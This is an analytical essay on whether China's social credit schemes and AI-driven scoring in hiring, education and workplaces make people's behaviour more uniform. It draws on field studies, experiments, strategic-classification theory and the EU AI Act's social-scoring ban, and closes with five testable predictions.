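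Blacklists have harsher consequences than city scores because several agencies can punish the same offender at once, but blacklists affect few people. In 28 model cities, MERICS counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies, equal to 0.5% of the population. Between 70% and 90% of the entries were for people who could afford to pay a debt or court-ordered fine but refused.

The technology is also simpler than its reputation suggests. In *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, Gan describes a village in Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, where Yang Qiuyun walked around each day recording her neighbours' good deeds with pen and paper. One man got two points for spending eight hours installing a basketball hoop, and another got 30 for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan (about $445). At those rates, a point required four hours of work or a 100-yuan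 donation, so a villager without money to spare would have to work 120 hours to earn as many points as the television donor. Two other villagers got ten points each for having a son in the army in Tibet.

IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports on a study by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University. Lin argues that AI could help agencies assess risks and find people who need welfare, but that without strict limits on data, a tool for managing risk could be used to watch people's behaviour. He describes the present system as fragmented, with only a limited number of cities rating their residents.

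### What the national rules cover

China has no national social credit law. The government had a first draft ready for internal review in December 2020, but in January 2026 NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, a page that tracks the bill, still listed it as not enacted. The bill is also missing from the legislature's plan for the year, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), which lists bills for continued review, first review and preparatory work. It was still absent after the plan was revised in April.

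In March 2026, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the year's main national measure, a plan for rating companies, which Backer (2026) translates in *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*. Government departments will grade firms from A to D at least once a year, under rules they must publish. Central departments have until the end of 2026 to clean up local ratings of firms that don't follow the national rules for their industry. For firms that want to clear a bad mark from their record, the plan refers to a 2025 measure on "credit repair".

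Neither the draft law nor the March plan sets a common standard for city schemes that cover residents, so these schemes depend on local rules. But MERICS reports that the central government banned punishments for low scores and minor offences, and that cities dropped some of their more intrusive ideas. Suzhou, for example, never carried out a plan to penalise video gamers, and officials in Weihai decided not to count jaywalking or running red lights.

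### Meritown's 389 rules

The social credit scheme in Meritown, a city of one million people in north-east China, is atypical. It covers a wider range of behaviour than any other in the country, and officials treat it as a national model. Liu and Rona-Tas studied its 2019 rulebook and 45 other policy documents, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials.

The rulebook has 124 rules that reward good conduct and 265 that punish bad conduct. Banks and agencies such as the traffic police send in data, and staff of village and residential committees report everyday matters like how people dispose of their rubbish. Residents start at 1,000 points, an A, and can move between eight grades from AAA to D. Those at the top get perks like discounts on heating bills, and those at the bottom face police monitoring. Residents can appeal online.

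| Conduct | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| 300 hours of volunteering | +50 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Helping with disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Working as a private tutor, for a public school teacher | −20 |
| Bankruptcy of one's firm, for its head | −50 |
| Drunk-driving conviction | An AAA resident drops straight to B |

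A resident could therefore abuse a relative, volunteer for 300 hours and end up with the same score as before. The score adds up very different acts as if they were interchangeable, whereas a court would consider intent and context.

Most of the offences were already illegal or against regulations. This is true of 66% of the offences for which residents lose points and 83% of the 71 "severe" ones that immediately lower a resident's grade. If residents committed fewer of these, they would be complying with existing law, and a researcher would have to separate the effect of the score from that of ordinary fines and arrests.

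The remaining rules extend the city's authority to lawful conduct. Political offences make up a quarter of the severe offences, more than any other category, and 67% of them involve petitioning the local government. Chinese law allows petitioning, although local officials often discourage it. If a resident dropped a complaint to protect a grade, that would be a clear chilling effect, and simple deterrence would explain it, since the rulebook specifies the penalty. The brief doesn't report whether residents petitioned less.

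Meritown's score, like the one in Tirole's *Digital Dystopia*, combines political obedience and personal decency in a single grade. This should make a bad grade less shameful, because a neighbour who sees only the letter can't tell whether the resident beat a relative or petitioned the city.

The rules could also make people more alike in some ways and less alike in others. The penalties, if they work, mainly bring offenders' behavior closer to everyone else's, as credit scores do with late payers. But volunteers earn more points for more hours, so if the people who already volunteer respond most, the gap between them and other residents will grow.

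According to the brief, rural residents face 28% of the penalties but get only 6% of the opportunities for reward, while urban residents face 12% of the penalties and get 48% of the opportunities. A rural and an urban resident who respond equally to the scheme could therefore end up with quite different grades because of where they live.

### Scores that residents don't know about

A score can't motivate someone who has never heard of it. Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, had won national awards for its scoring scheme, Osmanthus, but few of the dozens of people reporters interviewed there in 2019 had heard of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China's trial program to rate citizens on public behavior*. One resident who volunteered for about 24 hours a week didn't know she had a score until the reporters helped her look it up. At the office where people could ask about their scores, the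 self-service machine was unplugged. About ten people came in each day, mostly small-business owners checking whether they had been removed from a financial blacklist.

Residents of Suzhou started with 100 points and could earn up to 200. Of the 13 million people in the system, about one in eight had more than 100 points, and only 4,731 had fewer, all of whom had defaulted on loans or disobeyed court rulings. More than 11 million had exactly 100. Their conduct surely varied, so the identical scores show how little the city recorded about them.

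Take-up was low elsewhere too. MERICS reported that about 5% of people had activated an account in Xiamen, 1.5% in Wuhu and 15% in Hangzhou, and that even fewer used their accounts regularly. Hangzhou's scheme has grown since then, though people can register for a discount without changing their conduct to earn it. Chen and Grossklags report more than five million registered users there, which would be about 40% of the population implied by MERICS's figure.

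MERICS calls participation in the pilots fully voluntary, while Chen and Grossklags describe it as compulsory. Both could be right, since Suzhou, for example, gave everyone a score but residents could ignore it. In most cities people lose little by ignoring their score, because the schemes mainly offer rewards, such as parking discounts or deposit-free library loans, and rarely mention penalties for individuals.

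In 44 interviews about local government schemes, most of the Chinese citizens interviewed viewed the schemes positively but did not actively take part, so low take-up doesn't mean that people object. Some didn't know that their city had a scheme. Others thought that keeping up a good score would take too much effort, found the benefits unappealing, or worried about privacy and the accuracy of the algorithm. But people may find it easier to express approval of a government project than criticism, so their behavior is probably a better guide than what they say.

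Some residents do have reason to care about their scores. A man in Yiwu said a bank had refused him a loan because a traffic officer took three points off his score for not giving way to pedestrians. Those loans required at least 100 points, so the cutoff matters mainly to people near it who want to borrow.

More people may worry about the blacklists. In a newspaper survey cited by MERICS, 83.9% of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it. During the pandemic, the city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. In Inner Mongolia, authorities threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that had switched to teaching in Mandarin. Threats like these could well deter lawful behaviour, but authorities can make them without computing a score.

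Chen and Grossklags suggest that some cities may keep their formulas vague on purpose, so that people follow the rules more strictly for fear of losing points. Penney's theory of chilling would also predict this effect. Changde publishes its points, including 20 for a charitable donation and minus 30 for breaking a public smoking ban, while Hangzhou keeps its model secret. Comparing residents' behaviour in the two cities would be a useful test, but Chen and Grossklags worked from policy documents and public platforms and didn't measure behaviour. A secret formula is also unlikely to frighten people who don't know about the score.

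### Who earns the points in Longshan

The largest set of records on residents' behaviour comes from a northern Chinese city that researchers call Longshan. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, presented at a conference in August 2026, analyses 2,362,201 records of participation from 2019 to 2023. The researchers also interviewed 135 people and observed the scheme for ten months.

Residents can earn points through a community channel, which gives low scores, or a city channel, which gives high ones. Volunteer hours are supposed to determine which channel an activity belongs to, but the people running the scheme apply this rule flexibly. Most residents take part only occasionally and through the community channel. A small group takes part often, through several routes but mainly in the city channel, and gets the highest scores.

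The most active and highest-scoring participants are *dama*, middle-aged and older women with plenty of free time and strong connections to the people who run the scheme. Freelance or retired sanitation and maintenance workers also have free time and have taken part repeatedly, but their scores are close to zero, which the researchers attribute mainly to their lack of connections.

Two residents can do similar things for their neighbourhood and get very different scores because only one of them knows the organisers, which makes the scores a seriously flawed measure of conduct. It also weakens the incentive to take part, since a retired street cleaner who has turned up several times and still has almost no points has learned that effort isn't enough to earn them.

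The records don't show whether the scheme made anyone more civic-minded. The *dama* may have been volunteering for years before the city began to count their hours. If so, the scheme has mostly given them points for what they already did. If it led them to volunteer more while most residents didn't change their behavior, it made residents less alike. To find out, researchers would need to know how much the same people volunteered before the scheme started, including through activities that earn no points.

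### Whether the effects concentrate on officials and Party members

Officials have much more at stake than other residents. In Meritown, public servants must earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 volunteering has been the only way to earn them. The city also scores government staff on conduct it doesn't score in other people, such as playing cards at work or having a bad attitude towards clients. In return, they have more ways to reach the top grades than ordinary residents, who depend mostly on small rewards for volunteering.

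A yearly minimum is a cutoff score with a valuable reward, and according to the model of score design, such a cutoff could make people more alike. Suppose that five officials would naturally volunteer for 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours a year, and that promotion requires 20. If they all want promotion, they will volunteer for 20, 20, 20, 20 and 40 hours. The average rises from 15 to 24 hours, and the standard deviation falls from 14 to 8. These numbers are invented, but the sign of such an effect in real records would be many officials stopping just after they reach the minimum.

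The officials' volunteering would also become weaker evidence of generosity. As in Bénabou and Tirole's model, an observer who knows that promotion depends on volunteering can't tell the generous officials from the ambitious ones.

The evidence from Longshan is less clear. Working middle-aged Party members are only the second most active group, behind the *dama*, because they have less free time. They have plenty of social connections, so they might be expected to come first if the scheme affected them especially strongly. But Party members and public servants are different groups, and there is no evidence that Longshan has Meritown's promotion rule.

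I think officials are the group most likely to have changed their behaviour, because they know about the scheme and risk their careers if they ignore it. I am inferring this from their incentives, as nobody has published a comparison of officials' conduct before and after the promotion rule.

### Why the pilot cities reveal little about residents

Because some cities joined the national pilot programme earlier than others, researchers could compare changes in early cities with changes in late ones. These comparisons are much better suited to studying firms than residents, because a pilot city might not score its residents at all. MERICS found that companies were the system's main target, and according to Chen and Grossklags, every locally registered company is subject to its city's scheme, which includes penalties as well as rewards.

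The central government also gives cities little reason to concentrate on residents. It scores cities out of 100 and ranks them every month. Chen and Grossklags calculate that 53 of the points depend on four indicators that focus on the credit system for enterprises, such as how well public credit data help small firms borrow. The scoring system does not clearly reward a city for setting up a points scheme for individuals.

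Another 28 points are for collecting credit data and keeping them accurate and secure, which gives cities a reason to exaggerate how much they have. MERICS had already found such exaggeration. Many model cities reported collecting more than a billion pieces of information, although even model cities produced at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident. The amount of data a city reports is therefore a poor measure of how closely it watches people.

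Even if a comparison found that petty crime, for example, fell faster in pilot cities, the scoring schemes might not be the cause. The government chose some of these cities as models, and they may have been better run to begin with. The personal schemes are also most common in China's richer east.

### What showing people each other's scores does

Controlled experiments avoid these problems, but they have to simplify the score. Genevsky (2025), in *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, reports three experiments in which participants learned about a social credit score with three grades, A, B and C. In the first two, participants answered questions about their education, finances and moral behaviour and then got a grade supposedly based on their answers, though Genevsky assigned the grades at random.

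The first experiment, with 1,116 online participants, measured cooperation. In each round, four players each decided how much of 50 cents to put into a shared pot. The experimenter tripled the pot and divided it equally, so for every 4 cents a player put in, each of the four got 3 cents. A player therefore earned the most by giving nothing, even though the group earned the most when everyone gave everything.

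Seeing the grades reduced contributions by an average of 1.83, less than 4% of the stake if the unit is cents. Some players saw grades only in later rounds, so they might simply have become less generous with time. But Genevsky found the same pattern when he compared them with players who had seen grades from the start.

How players treated each other varied more than the averages show. Players gave less to groups with lower grades, and those with an A cut their contributions to such groups the most. A players also gave the least overall, the opposite of what we would expect if a good label made people want to live up to it.

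In the second experiment, 773 students played a game that measures trust. One player sends some of ten credits to a partner, the experimenter triples the amount, and the partner decides how much to return. Students sent 0.17 credits less when they could see grades, a very small drop. There was only one round without grades, and it came first, so I would not rely much on this average. The partner's grade had a much clearer effect. Students sent more to partners with higher grades, and also returned more to them than to lower-graded partners who had sent similar amounts.

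In the third experiment, 557 students saw other players' grades and how much they had given in an earlier round, then rated them on traits like trustworthiness. Generosity improved everyone's ratings, but it helped people with low grades less. By Genevsky's estimates, giving $10 instead of nothing raised an A player's trustworthiness rating by about 0.8 points more than a C player's, on a seven-point scale.

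Because the grades were random and never changed, these experiments test the effect of a label, but not whether people behave better to earn a good grade, which is the main purpose of the Chinese schemes. A real score might also be partly accurate, which would make it more reasonable to trust strangers with high scores. The players were online workers and university students, and in most rounds they saw other players' grades without having to look them up. In Suzhou, hardly anyone looked up even their own score. The village in Rongcheng is more like the experiments, since it praises high scorers on its bulletin boards.

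The labelling effect could still weaken the incentive in a real scheme. If neighbours give a low-scoring person less credit for the same good deed, that person gains less from doing it, and low scorers are the people whose conduct the city most wants to change. They might try harder to escape the label or stop trying. An experiment could test this by letting players' actions change their grades.

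## Will more capable AI make people conform more? The argument premise by premise

In Rongcheng, Yang Qiuyun recorded her neighbours' good deeds with pen and paper, which limits how much conduct a village can score. AI could remove that limit, and many people who worry about rated societies expect whole populations to become more alike as a result. Their argument needs five premises:

1. AI makes much more of what people do cheap to read and score.
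2. The scores carry stakes, such as a job, a loan or a degree.
3. People know that they are being scored.
4. They share a view of what the scores reward.
5. They can't cheaply leave, fake the conduct or get something else to produce it for them.

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion follows only if people also share a view of an ideal level, or of a cutoff that nearly everyone can reach and wants to reach. This is because a score on which more is always better can leave the differences between people intact.

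The argument also requires all five premises to hold in the same setting. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. The true figure is probably higher, because the premises make each other more likely. For example, people try harder to find out about a score that could lose them a job.

### Cheap reading and misreading

AI already scores a lot of recorded speech and text. Call-centre software rates every call, whereas supervisors used to sample a few. ChatGPT graded captions for less than a hundredth of what graduate students cost. People's Daily Online reported in *As Chinese universities use AI detectors to screen theses, questions arise* (2026) that some universities now check each thesis for its "AI rate", the share of the text that a detector attributes to AI.

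The same has happened in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a company whose software scores how job applicants play a set of online games. The positions in the study drew an average of 2,404 applications each, far more than a recruiter could read. Assessments that use games or video are among the fastest-growing kinds of automated screening.

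But automated reading can be inaccurate. One Chinese student revised a thesis five times, and an AI detector still flagged 30% of it as AI-written. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment with 211 American undergraduates in which a detector flagged 6.6% of the text from students who weren't allowed to use AI. A few of those students may have cheated, but some of the flags were probably false alarms.

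Random errors weaken a score's influence, since a student who can't lower the AI rate by rewriting has little reason to keep trying. But consistent errors could change people's behavior in odd ways. For example, if a detector mistakes plain, orderly prose for AI writing, students who compare notes may all start to avoid it. Researchers could test for this by comparing theses from before and after a university adopted the rule.

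AI also can't use information that nobody records. More than 11 million people in Suzhou had the same score because the city had so little data on them, and a better model wouldn't have helped. But AI can get more out of records that agencies already hold separately. IANS reports an example from the legal scholar Lin Jianxing, a platform in Anhui province that combines government databases to find people on low incomes who may need welfare.

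### Whether the scores will matter

Some of these scores already have serious consequences. A student in China whose thesis passes the plagiarism check can still be barred from defending it if a detector rates too much of the text as AI-generated. The pymetrics hiring software recommended against 41.8% of applications, and employers typically reject those applicants without human review.

*AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which over 70% of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. This broader figure is harder to interpret because it counts a tool that assigns shifts the same as one that helps set pay.

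Lin's study, published in October 2026 in the *Journal of Sichuan Normal University*, describes how stakes can build up without any formal penalty. Lin argues that social ratings may not appear to change anyone's legal rights, but can influence how people fare in healthcare, lending and government programmes. The argument is about what agencies could do, and IANS reports no measurements of how residents respond. In the existing city schemes, most residents have little to lose, and few take notice of their scores.

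There is a more general objection. AI can multiply the number of scores, but an employer has only so much pay to attach to them. Suppose a firm puts all its incentives on one behaviour, with a closer-is-better score of weight 1. In the model of score design, the variance of that behaviour falls by 75%. If the firm spreads the same weight evenly over ten behaviours, each has a weight of 0.1, and its variance falls by only 17%:

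1 / (1 + 0.1)² ≈ 0.83

Scoring everything might therefore make people slightly more alike in many ways instead of much more alike in one. The calculation assumes that changing one behaviour doesn't make it harder to change another, and it doesn't apply to a government that can keep adding new penalties.

### Silent scores

A student whose degree depends on an AI rating knows about it. Other people won't know they are being rated, because software can score records they created for another purpose. Many British telecoms workers were unaware of new technology at their own workplaces.

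Even people who know about an assessment may not know how widely its results are used. pymetrics kept applicants' game results and reused them for any other applications within 330 days. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer. Someone who applied within that period to two employers that shared a model might think they had two chances, even though their second score was bound to be the same as the first.

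Secret scoring can't change how people behave, even when it decides what happens to them, and raters who fear gaming have a reason to keep their scoring secret. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, argue that secrecy isn't a robust defence, since details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. But the freelancers Rahman studied couldn't work out the rule used to score them even after years of results, so secrecy may last longer in practice than that argument suggests.

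If people come to suspect that software reads everything, they may hold back even where nothing is scored. The Snowden disclosures gave millions of people grounds for that suspicion, but the effect on what they read and searched for was modest.

### One model, many employers

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on similar ones. According to *Monocultural Biases* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan laid the theoretical groundwork in 2021 by showing how a shared hiring algorithm could leave the labour market as a whole worse off. Employers who share an algorithm all overlook the same good candidates, whereas if they judged separately, one might spot a candidate another had missed.

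Bommasani and colleagues tested whether this happens, using 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, compared with about 3% if each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with about one person in 6,000 under the same assumption.

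That comparison is rough, because positions differ and people who keep applying have often already been rejected. But rejections also exceeded a more careful baseline that used each position's own rejection rate. Other researchers had earlier sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and the rejections in that study were consistent with the firms deciding independently.

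Part of the excess may come from reusing old results. An applicant who played the games badly one afternoon had those results count in every application for most of a year. This hurts the applicant, but it would happen with any shared exam, even if each employer marked it differently.

pymetrics scored applicants differently for different employers. It usually trained a separate model for each client, using at least 50 of the client's current employees as examples of success. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them. People who applied only to jobs like those they had sought would have needed about 25 applications to be almost sure of at least one recommendation.

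Large language models may bring employers closer to a true monoculture, because a firm can use a general-purpose model to judge applicants without training its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Monocultural Biases* cites another 2025 study in which some people were rejected by every language model tested.

All of this evidence is about outcomes. The same applicants can fail everywhere without anyone having changed their behaviour, and pymetrics applicants had little chance to learn what its games rewarded. But monoculture does make it more useful to learn what a model rewards. A trick that works on a model used by 100 employers can help with many applications instead of one, which makes it worth passing on. Shared beliefs about AI may also matter more than shared software. In the AI assessment effect, people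 presented themselves as analytical because they held similar beliefs about AI in general.

The opposite is also possible, because the technology that lets many firms use one model also lets one firm set a different target for each person. Suppose software sets each of the five call-centre workers a target of two more empathetic phrases than she would naturally use, and penalises her for going over or under it. With a weight of 1, each worker moves halfway to her target and uses one more phrase than she naturally would.

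| Target | What the five choose | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 for everyone | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Two above her own level | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 7 | 8 |

Under personal targets, everyone complies without becoming more alike. An employer that mainly wants improvement might well prefer this, since a worker who is already at 10 doesn't have to improve to meet a common target of 10. A bank or university that has to compare people can't use personal targets as easily.

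### The price of faking

Strategic classification is the study of rules for sorting people who can alter what the rule measures. Hardt and colleagues describe it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant then changes his details if acceptance is worth more to him than the effort or expense of changing them.

Their example starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a place is worth £100 to a family, books cost £2 each, and the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books. A family will buy up to 49 books, because 50 would cost as much as the place is worth. If the school admits anyone with at least 101 books, a family with 52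 can buy 49 more and get in.

The school can anticipate this and raise the cutoff to 150, so that only families who already own at least 101 books find it worthwhile to qualify. It now admits the children it wanted. But the families that owned between 101 and 149 books have all had to buy enough to reach exactly 150, and their reading hasn't changed.

Generative AI has made application letters easier to write, just as cheaper books would make this school's cutoff easier to meet. If the price of a book fell to 10p for everyone, the school could raise the cutoff to 1,100 books and still admit the right families. If it fell for only half of them, no single cutoff would work, because one low enough for families who still pay £2 would let in nearly everyone who pays 10p.

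*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) analyses this unequal case. In their model, an employer can see credentials and work history but has to infer other qualities from material that applicants can embellish, such as cover letters. As applicants' ability to embellish becomes more unequal, the best hiring rule ends up selecting almost exactly the people it would select from credentials and work history alone. Qian and Yu count applicants' wasted effort against a hiring rule, and the result holds however complicated the rule is.

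The result assumes that, among people with the same credentials, skill at embellishing is unrelated to hidden quality. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker writers most, which would violate that assumption. They also find that letters can keep a small role. An employer can accept people with strong credentials directly and let some of the others qualify through a demanding written application.

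Evidence from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short contracts, fits the general prediction. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that a customised application was a useful sign of a worker's ability before language models became common and far less informative afterwards. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that employers responded by giving more weight to other signals, such as past work on the site.

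This partly weakens the argument and partly supports it. Once a cover letter stops mattering, applicants have less reason to write the approved kind. But a work history takes years to build, and a chatbot can't produce one. If employers rely more on such records, people may conform in which courses and first jobs they choose, which would affect their lives much more than a formulaic cover letter does.

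Real people also calculate less neatly than the Contestant. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people try to manipulate classifiers in ways that differ substantially from what the rational model predicts. Some may refuse to buy books they won't read at any price, and others may buy them even when it isn't worth it.

### Letting AI do the conforming

Delegating work to AI can raise a person's score without changing the person. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, some students could use AI while they studied a technical topic and wrote an essay. Those who had it do the work for them submitted essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, this advantage had disappeared. Probably only six or seven students delegated the work this way, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

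AI help doesn't always make the work itself more alike. Studies disagree, apparently because they measure different things:

- *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) analysed 6,875 essays and found that AI help cut the variance of one structural feature by a factor of up to 4.6. The essays were pulled towards a target level, as under a closer-is-better score. A reduction that large means each essay moved slightly more than halfway. With different instructions, the same AI model made essays more varied.
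- An analysis of 880,000 texts, cited in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), found that style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same.
- Contractor and Reyes found no increase in similarity, although access to AI raised the share of text that their detector flagged by 22 percentage points. Most of their students used AI to explain concepts rather than to draft.

The students' later essays, which they wrote without AI, matter more for whether people themselves conform. These essays showed no sign of AI's style. But the students had used AI for at most 35 minutes, and years of daily use could have a different effect. Contractor and Reyes cite evidence that people's speech has begun to include words that language models favour.

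Delegating writing to AI can also hurt an applicant's chances. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, especially those by international applicants. Yet people who submitted AI-written essays were admitted less often than similar applicants who didn't. Admissions officers could often recognise AI writing, and they marked down essays they suspected were AI-written.

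As AI assistants take on more tasks, people could let them act on their behalf as well as write for them. If a worker lets an AI answer her customers, software that scores her politeness is actually scoring the AI's. Messages from her whole department might become equally courteous while she and her colleagues differ as much as before. Scores for driving or being at a desk are harder to satisfy this way, though self-driving cars could change that for driving.

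### What European law forbids

A law can defeat the argument by making one of its premises false. The European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring since 2 February 2025. Kuo (2024) explains in *Social Credit System in China* that the ban in the first draft applied only to public authorities. Legislators then extended it to private companies. Kuo also quotes the Chinese policy slogan "dishonest in one area, facing restrictions everywhere", which roughly describes what the Act forbids.

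The EU AI Act's ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a town that withdraws benefits from residents whose scores fall because they volunteer too little or return library books late. A scheme that offers only rewards may also be illegal, because favouring some people means treating others less well.

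Meritown's scheme resembles the Commission's example, but this ban wouldn't cover a clerk who added up points by hand, because the clerk wouldn't be using an AI system. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, noted that authorities had not yet announced any enforcement of the ban.

The uses that remain legal matter more for most people. Subject to other laws, lenders may score borrowers on their finances, insurers may charge risky drivers more, employers may evaluate staff, and platforms may collect star ratings from customers. The ban therefore blocks the general citizen score, for which there is little evidence of any effect on behaviour, but allows the narrower scores that do affect behaviour.

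A separate rule bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. It should prevent EU employers from scoring workers' moods from their voices, as Voci's software did with Angela.

Most other AI used to evaluate workers counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, transparency and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's statement *Artificial Intelligence*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this includes systems used in employment.

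The duties should eventually apply widely. Draft guidelines cover freelancers and platform workers as well as employees, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a system can still be high-risk if it heavily influences the outcome, so an employer can't avoid the duties just by having a manager sign off on each decision. But these duties don't stop an employer from tying pay to a score.

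Some European rules may even strengthen the argument that more capable AI will make people conform more. The EU's highest court has ruled that people are entitled to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that affect them, including the procedures and principles behind a score. This protects people from arbitrary treatment, but it could also give them more similar ideas of what a score rewards, as could the transparency rules for work platforms.

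### Five predictions

Each of these predictions applies only if its condition is met, and each comes with a result that would count against it.

1. If an employer ties pay to a published ideal level, such as a speaking speed, the same workers will become more alike on that behaviour within months and will drift apart again if the scoring stops. It would count against this if their standard deviation didn't fall. If it fell but stayed low after the scoring ended, workers' habits or tastes may have changed, as Foucault's account suggests.

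2. If software instead sets each worker a target relative to her own past, the average will move but the spread will barely change. A fall in spread as large as under a common target would count against this.

3. If universities and employers score writing that AI can produce, submitted work will become more alike in style, while what the same people write or say unaided will change much less. The prediction fails if their unaided writing and speech converge just as quickly.

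4. If employers stop trusting letters and rely on work histories, applicants' courses and first jobs will become more alike in the fields where this happens. This is the least certain of the five, because different employers may value different histories. It would be wrong if those choices stayed as varied as in fields where letters still count.

5. If a city uses AI to score far more conduct but still offers only small perks, most residents will carry on as before. A lasting change among residents with no job or loan at stake, compared with similar people in cities without a scheme, would count against this.
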